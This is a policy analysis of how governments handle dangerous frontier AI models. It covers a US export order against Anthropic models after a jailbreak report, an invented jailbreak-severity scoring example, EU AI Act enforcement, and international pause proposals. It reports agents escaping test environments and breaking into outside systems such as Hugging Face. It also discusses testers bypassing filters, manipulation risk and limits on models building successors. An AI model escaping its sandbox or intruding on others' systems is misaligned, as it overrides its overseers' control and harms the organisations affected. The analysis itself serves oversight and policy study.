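The dispute was hard to resolve partly because there was no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic is drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has proposed four criteria. The example below uses them to score an invented jailbreak of Heron, a coding model from Tern's developer, Larkfield. The scale from 0 to 3 is also invented.

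| Criterion | What raises the score | The Heron jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes users far beyond the tools they already have | Heron finds 13 of 20 flaws planted in a test program; the best freely available tool also finds 13 | 0 |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Works for one kind of task out of eight | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little effort | Works on the first try nine times in ten | 3 |
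| Discoverability | Others can easily obtain the technique | Already on a public forum | 3 |

The total is 7 out of 12, which sounds fairly serious. Suppose another jailbreak lets experts attack power stations in ways that were previously beyond them, but takes weeks of skilled work and is known only to its discoverer. It might score 3, 2, 1 and 1, which is also 7. Adding the scores therefore rates a jailbreak that could cause a disaster the same as the Heron jailbreak, which gives people nothing new. Multiplying them would give Heron 0 and the other 6. Anthropic's outline doesn't specify how to combine the criteria, and the choice could decide which models stay on sale.

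Scores can also change overnight. If the discoverer of the power station jailbreak posted it online, its discoverability would go from 1 to 3.

Anthropic's tests of Amazon's technique amount to a score of 0 for capability gain. Officials could have repeated the tests and argued about the result, which would have been more productive than arguing over whether a jailbreak was "narrow". An independent body should do the scoring, and CAISI would be a natural choice. A developer has a reason to score its own product low, and some of the companies drafting the framework sell rival models.

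The framework is meant to guide governments as well as developers, but Anthropic's outline doesn't set a score at which a government should suspend a model. For the worst jailbreaks, the company promises only to start adding preliminary defences as soon as it confirms their severity.

### The steps that officials skipped

In the usual sequence, a flag like Amazon's report would have led to a consultation, a formal finding and a corrective action plan before any suspension. In June, less than a day and a half passed between Jassy's call and the letter. The government published no finding, and Anthropic had no chance to answer one in writing. Most of the missing steps came after the models were offline, when the government and Anthropic examined the evidence and agreed on fixes.

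Interim measures often work in this order, and the letter is best understood as an interim measure. But an urgent EU airline ban is public, and the airline can challenge it in court. The Anthropic case began and ended with private letters. Nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

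Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. Legion, a customer that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, brought the court challenge. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion dropped the case after the department lifted the controls, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026).

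Anthropic chose to negotiate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed its best product back quickly, and a lawsuit could have taken much longer than 18 days. Sarepta made a similar calculation over Elevidys. A right of appeal is of little use to a developer in this position unless the appeal is very fast.

In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed there had been no review by other departments and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis,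 he said this was CAISI's role.

His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought highly even of the old safeguards. Perhaps CAISI had not finished its assessment on 12 June, or had assessed something other than the safeguards. Even a short public summary of the evaluation would have cleared this up.

Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on the release of advanced models but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

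### The charge of political motive

Anthropic and the administration were already in a bitter dispute. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The President told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never given to an American company. After the June order, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated it. The R Street Institute saw the order as a selective use of export controls against a disfavoured company, because the same technique worked on rival models that faced no controls.

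The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon justified in excluding Claude on national security grounds (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling was about the export order.

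Other facts make revenge a less likely motive. The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from hurting it. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which is at least a technical reason for treating Anthropic differently. The government lifted the controls within three weeks and asked OpenAI to restrict its next model.

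Genuine alarm probably prompted the order, and bad relations probably made officials less willing to believe Anthropic's explanations. The government has published no criteria, so nobody outside it can tell how much each factor mattered. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted by MeriTalk, agrees that the government must be able to block an advanced model in extraordinary situations, but wants these decisions insulated "from impulse and political favoritism".

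### Users and allies

Legion's description of its losses seems exaggerated for a tool that had been available for three days, especially since its competitors lost Fable at the same time. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems had a better complaint. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government approved more than 100 American companies and agencies for renewed access on 26 June. Foreign partners had to wait longer. National Law Review describes Mythos as still restricted to approved US institutions after Fable's return, so a bank in Seoul or Paris could be left without a defensive tool that its American rivals had.

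The order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 until the second letter, including some who may have been needed to fix the fault. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at US laboratories from the most advanced models but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

Allied governments worried about depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, this would damage American AI companies and the economies that rely on them. Users can download the leading Chinese models and run them on their own computers, where a US order cannot shut them off. National Law Review notes that these models accounted for about 61 per cent of the text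 processed on OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to different models. Their share began growing well before June, so most of the growth must have other causes, such as lower prices. But the order gave foreign buyers another reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve.

A home regulator may overlook that its suspension can leave other governments feeling mistreated. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, most other countries had already done so and had no reason to feel that way. In June, the United States decided for every country that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would go offline, and other governments had no say in when the models came back.

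### The voluntary scheme and GPT-5.6

A week before Fable's release, President Trump had ordered a milder procedure. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides using a classified set of tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

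The R Street Institute argues that the Fable order imposed the kind of mandatory approval that the President had just ruled out. But the President's order provides only that its section on testing does not authorise a mandatory licence. It doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using its powers under other laws. Still, developers who read the President's order on 2 June could reasonably have expected a less severe measure than a 90-minute deadline.

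OpenAI was the next to release a major model. On 25 June Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

OpenAI agreed, and the next day it launched the strongest version, Sol, for customers whose names it had shared with the government. In OpenAI's tests, Sol had not reached the company's threshold for critical cyber risk. It had found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working one. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described its cooperation as voluntary but did not want this kind of government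 access process to become the "long-term default". The restricted phase lasted about two weeks.

A limited release does less damage than a suspension, because customers don't lose something they already use. It also gives testers time to find faults while few people have access. But OpenAI and its customers had no finding to dispute, and critics objected that the government had published no criteria for approving customers and offered no appeal.

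The arrangement was also probably not fully voluntary, since it came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the President's procedure. Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid relies on the same kind of threat, but it also relies on companies knowing what the regulator wants, which the government kept secret here.

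### Changes up to December 2026

The White House said in August that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, so only potential participants would know the details. The Next Web adds that the tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner found that the framework was still unpublished in October and that it remained unclear which models it covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only.

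The government has good reason to keep its tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. That reason doesn't apply to the threshold for a review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published limits in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. With a similar public limit for hacking ability, developers would know when to expect a review.

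In November the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule on remote access. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes controls on the use of advanced chips and servers through data centres in other countries. The announcement concerns hardware, so the rule does not settle whether a foreigner who sends a question to an AI model is receiving an export.

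Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, each company that trains or deploys advanced models should have internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

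The auditors will report to each company's board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A model that failed an audit could therefore stay on sale unless the company withdrew it or the Commerce Department sent another letter.

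## The EU AI Act: from information request to recall

The US government acted against Fable through private letters, while the EU's AI Act sets out publicly who may act against a general-purpose AI model, on what evidence, and how the developer can respond. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. The Commission can go as far as asking a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but so far it is known only to have sent requests for information, some about AI agents that got out of tests and into other organisations' computer systems.

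### The powers in order

Article 53 of the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds safety duties for the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

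The European Commission's enforcement powers are in Articles 89 to 94 and 101. The table draws on the Commission's pages for *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | Power | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Take complaints from companies that build on a model | A claim that the developer has breached Articles 53 to 55 |
| 90 | Take alerts from the scientific panel | The panel has reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model belongs among the most advanced |
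| 91 | Request documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance, or the panel makes a substantiated request |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93(1)(a) | Request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 93(1)(b) | Request measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
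| 93(1)(c) | Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 93(3) | Make a developer's commitments binding | The developer of a model with systemic risk offers them in a structured dialogue |
| 101 | Fine the developer | A deliberate or negligent breach, preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

In the Tern example, the pharmacy chain could complain through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A simple majority of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can issue an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission can ignore an alert, and it can also open a case without one.

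The AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue, which is a formal conversation with the developer, before it requests information, access to the model or a safety measure. The European Commission describes its technical talks with developers as a "first tool of choice", in line with Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. These commitments work like a corrective action plan.

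Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern before it can ask for a new safeguard, but it can ask for a withdrawal, the most severe measure, whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". In practice the difference may be small, because EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, and a withdrawal without good evidence would probably fail that test. The article also lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. It has no rule on what a developer that has withdrawn a model must show, or to whom, before it can sell the model again.

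Article 93 formally allows the Commission only to request measures, but a developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for breaching its duties, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

For a large company, a fine may be cheaper than a long withdrawal. Suppose Larkfield sells 10 billion euros' worth of services a year, a quarter of it in the EU. The maximum fine is 300 million euros, or about 44 days of its EU sales. If Larkfield expected a withdrawal to last six months, it might lose less money by refusing and paying the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which could rise until the company complied, but only where it explains how to set the amount. It only empowers the Commission to impose fines. The Commission could probably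 fine Larkfield again for continuing to refuse, and business customers might leave a supplier openly defying the law. Still, the Commission needs the developer to act, whereas Malaysia could block Grok in a day without xAI's cooperation.

### Testing the model

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details of evaluations and fines. The Commission can request access to a model through the interface that customers' software uses, as well as access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Its testers may inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it, and they can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

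Through the ordinary interface, a tester can see only how the finished product behaves. If a filter blocks 99 dangerous requests in 100, the tester mostly learns about the filter. With internal access, the tester can switch the filter off and see what the model would do for someone who got past it. Testers also need access to the infrastructure to check whether an agent can leave its test environment.

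The Commission may also make the developer switch off the logs that would record the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret, as the US government does with its hacking tests. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, objected to this in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), pointing out that companies need logs to notice intruders and that Article 55 obliges them to protect their models. Secrecy and security are both reasonable concerns. An outside firm could keep the logs sealed during the evaluation and open them only if someone suspected a break-in.

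The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert. That is probably unavoidable, because many of the people who can test advanced models have worked with the few companies that make them. A developer can give reasons for objecting to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

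CCIA Europe also complained that the Commission may directly appoint members of the scientific panel to evaluate models. An expert could then vote for an alert about a model and later test whether the alert was right. The Commission could easily avoid this by choosing panel members who had not worked on the alert, much as EMA's safety committee puts a different member in charge of a re-examination.

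### Answering the Commission

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons. The draft allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes.

The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see all the documents open to inspection without those redactions, but they may not show them to the developer. Internal papers of the Commission and the scientific panel stay closed to everyone, so a developer could read the evidence behind an alert without learning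 how the panel had debated it.

The 21 days apply to fines. For a request to restrict or withdraw a model, Article 94 applies the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on product checks. Article 18 requires the authority to give its exact grounds and allow the company at least 10 working days to respond. So a developer may get less time to contest losing its European market than to contest a fine. If the matter is urgent, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

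### Stopping a model on preliminary evidence

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the developer appears, on a first look at the evidence, to have broken the Act.

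This is narrower than a rule that compares the expected harm with the harm suspension would cause. Under that rule, a 5 per cent chance that the finding in the Tern example was right could justify a suspension if the harm might be irreversible. But a Commission official who thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the developer complied can hardly claim a prima facie infringement. The power also doesn't cover a model that is dangerous even though its developer has followed every rule. On the other hand, Article 5(3) doesn't mention the harm to users from losing the model, though the Commission would have to consider it under the general principle of proportionality.

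CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete Article 5(3). It argued that the AI Act and the law on product checks allow such measures only against AI systems, which are the finished products, and not against the models inside them. An implementing regulation fills in the details of a law and can't add powers to it. CCIA Europe also objected that the article gives developers no right to a hearing before an order is issued, and that an order could disrupt many products built on the same model. An order might also be impossible to carry out for models with published weights.

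The Commission would likely reply that it already has this power, because Article 93 of the Act lets it ask for a model to be restricted or withdrawn, and an interim measure is an urgent version of that. The Act's recital 164 confirms that model developers have the rights in Article 18 of the law on product checks (Springlex, 2024), but that article expressly allows an authority to act first and hear the company afterwards.

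The Commission has the better argument about the hearing, but the objection about its powers is more serious. Article 101 authorises the Commission to write detailed rules for proceedings that may end in a fine, and Article 92 authorises rules for evaluations. Neither mentions interim measures. The Digital Services Act contains the power to order them in the law itself, and the Commission could have used it against X, so EU lawmakers can grant this power expressly when they want to. Article 93 also refers to requests rather than the orders in Article 5(3), and disobeying an interim order is not clearly a ground for a fine under Article 101.

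The Commission could avoid much of this argument by making an urgent request under Article 93 without relying on Article 5(3). The Act plainly gives it that power and makes refusal a ground for a fine.

A developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul an interim order and argue in the same case that Article 5(3) is invalid. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. They can also raise or lower fines. But the order stays in force during the case unless the developer persuades the court's president that waiting for judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges seldom regard lost revenue as irreparable. Judgments often take more than a year, so many developers would probably negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

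### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, but sources disagree about the date. An article on Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed the first use of the powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

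Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Not every developer of such models received a safety request, because the AI Office had already been in close contact with some of them. A separate set of requests, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

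Two incidents from the summer soon became the main subject. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), an outside testing partner had set up Anthropic's tests wrongly, so models meant to work in a simulation had real internet access.

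Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests were public by 14 October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. According to KultureGeek, the companies replied on 24 November.

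Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. Nothing had changed by 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

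These proceedings can lead to a fine, but they don't take a model off sale. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send preliminary findings, wait at least 21 days and give access to its file. It could request measures under Article 93 at the same time. Its interim power is less certain once a case is open, because Article 5(3) refers only to the period before proceedings begin, though that may just be careless drafting.

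### Models that are still in testing

Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. If the exclusion applies, the AI Office has no authority over the incidents, though the companies may still have broken hacking laws or owe compensation to the organisations affected. Companies could also argue that they need to know what the Act covers, since a fine can reach 3 per cent of their turnover.

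The case for the Commission begins with Article 55, which obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their most advanced models, as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before the sale were exempt. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so at least one duty starts before the sale. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

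A further argument is that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company is acting outside the laboratory, but these break-ins probably don't count as such testing. The Act defines it as a planned trial of an AI system to gather data on how well it works for its intended purpose, and nobody planned the break-ins.

The exemption for activity before a model goes on the market gives little protection to a company that was testing a model it already sold in the EU. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would do better to examine the company's general system for managing risks, which also covers the models it sells, because a weak system is easier to bring under Article 55 than a single failed experiment.

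The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, after the break-ins, so the companies may argue that it can't fine them for what happened before that date. The Commission could answer that the duties were already binding, or look at whether the weaknesses continued into August. It has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

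Even if the Commission wins this argument, a suspension would be poorly suited to the problem. Article 93 concerns a model's supply to the EU market, and withdrawing Claude from European customers would not make Anthropic's next security test in the United States any safer. Blocking a model's release until the developer fixed its test environment would give the developer a strong reason to do so, but the dangerous tests could continue in the meantime. Binding commitments would be more useful. For example, a developer could promise that before each test of a model with advanced hacking abilities, an outside engineer will check that the test environment has no route to the internet.

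### Manipulation and other diffuse harms

The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover many diffuse harms. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, it includes actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. The code of practice, which most large developers have signed, requires them to assess risks including harmful manipulation. A chatbot that pushed millions of users slightly towards false beliefs could therefore pose a systemic risk even if no single user suffered much.

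But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Tern's slightly generous advice on painkillers is an ordinary mistake that a much weaker model could also make, so Larkfield would have a good argument that it is not a systemic risk. A developer accused of manipulation could try to show that older chatbots are just as persuasive, much as Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable.

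The Commission can request mitigation only if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Testers can meet that standard fairly directly for hacking, by showing that a model breaks into a test system. To test for manipulation, they could recruit 20,000 people and have half discuss a proposed law with the model and the other half discuss cooking with it. Suppose 53 per cent of the first group then support the law, against 50 per cent of the second. The 95 per cent range for the difference is about 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points, so the model clearly changes some minds.

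It is much harder to say what this means for the EU. Suppose the model has 50 million European users, a tenth of them discuss such questions with it, and a fifth of the effect lasts until they vote. The estimate is then

50,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 30,000 people

If the assumptions about the tenth and the fifth could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be anywhere from about 3,300 to 270,000. The developer would also point out that newspapers and relatives change people's minds, and that persuasion isn't manipulation unless it misleads or exploits someone. The concern is serious, but a court might not find it substantiated.

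The developer may have much better evidence. Companies often release a new version of a model to a random share of users first and compare them with everyone else, which amounts to a randomised trial. With a million users in each group, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent in the share who talk to the chatbot for more than four hours a day would be about five times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. Heavy use isn't harm in itself, but a company could measure signs of distress or dependence in the same way. The Commission can ask for such results under Article 91 if it needs them to assess compliance. It would have to make sure that companies kept running these comparisons, because developers have a reason to stop if they expect a regulator to read the results.

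The Commission can also act without proving harm. If a developer never seriously tested its model for manipulation, it has breached its duty to assess risks, and the Commission can fine it. The Commission has taken this approach to TikTok under the Digital Services Act. A missing assessment is easy to prove, but it is a weaker basis for withdrawing a model, since the Commission would be taking a useful product from millions of people without knowing whether it had hurt any of them.

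### Staff and American pressure

The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Evaluations can take thousands of hours, as testing Fable's safeguards did, and 3,000 hours is nearly two years of work for one person. Outside experts can do some of this work for the Commission, but its own staff must still choose the tests, understand the results and defend them in court.

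The shortage gives the Office a reason to prefer tools that take less of its time. An information request leaves most of the work to the developer, and a binding commitment can spare the Office a long case. But relying on these tools could leave the Office dependent on what developers choose to tell it, as the FAA was with Boeing.

Political pressure from Washington also gives the Commission reason to be cautious. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an 890 million euro fine for Google under another digital law, and warned the EU of serious consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, so proceedings against them could bring a similar reaction. Before the Commission's AI Act powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged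 it to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

There is little sign so far that American pressure has stopped the Commission. It fined X and announced the Google fine despite American objections, and it sent its first AI Act requests three weeks after gaining the power to send them. The delay since the July disclosures could be due to a small staff and an untested law as easily as to pressure. Pressure would probably matter more if the Commission considered a withdrawal, which would also hurt the many European businesses that rely on American models. But the US government would find it awkward to object on principle, because in June it cut off Europeans' access to Fable.

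## Proposals for an international regime for frontier AI

The European Commission could ask a developer to withdraw a model that American officials consider safe, and no treaty provides a way to settle such a dispute. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed ways for governments or developers to act together on the most capable ("frontier") models. The proposals are fairly specific about what should trigger a stop but much vaguer about how anyone could contest it.

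### Early designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes "jurisdictional certification", an approach drawn from aviation. A new international organisation would certify countries whose supervision of AI met common standards. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling that country advanced chips. The country would regain access by improving its supervision. The scheme has no quick response to a single dangerous model from a well-supervised country.

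In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause some of its work and other developers should be told, so that they can pause related work too. They would resume once they had studied the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law could hold developers to the pause. Because its rivals also pause, a developer that reports a failure doesn't fall behind them. But those rivals must stop because of a test they didn't fail, which gives them a strong reason to dispute the result. Competition law may also forbid companies from agreeing to hold back their products.

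*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer can act by itself once a model is in use, by blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses or shutting the model down. In one hypothetical case, a company lets customers send more requests per hour, and political groups use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other safeguards.

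These options are more useful than a choice between full access and none. But the developer makes every decision, so a foreign government that thinks the response is too weak has no say in it.

### Treaties based on computing power

Most treaty drafts base their rules on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and governments can track the chips because few companies make them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the drafts and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers training models above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

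Under this treaty, crossing the compute threshold triggers an audit, which then produces the finding. That is sensible, because compute is only a rough guide to danger. The drafts' proposed thresholds differ by up to a factor of 10,000. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10^21 operations, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25.

Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every six months. A model that needs 1.6 × 10^25 operations today would need only 10^24 in two years, and would fall below PauseAI's threshold without being any less capable. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend a review every couple of months. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese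 report on figures that Anthropic published in December 2026, the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report to the government.

Some drafts add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and a third, above which nobody could. Bilge put the third at 2.5 × 10^25. These limits are closer to prohibitions than to suspensions, since the developer has no fault to fix. A draft by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others is an exception, because its ban would last only until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

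### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the development of frontier models without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The essay took its slogan from *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter did not ask for a procedure for acting against a particular model.

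Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines a US law for frontier developers. The proposal is closer to a suspension regime, but it is national. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable.

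The law would also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency such as CAISI, which examined Fable's safeguards, would set the thresholds, but Amodei doesn't propose any values. So a developer would know that improving safety could get a block lifted, but not how much improvement would be enough.

Another part of the plan resembles an automatic suspension. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait, which is meant to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. A longer wait is justified only if testers use the time to learn something about the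 model.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of this but asks who would audit the companies' risk assessments, and expects that a company could technically meet such a requirement with a poor report. The post also says that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### OpenAI's capability limits

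OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, appeared on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the test for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

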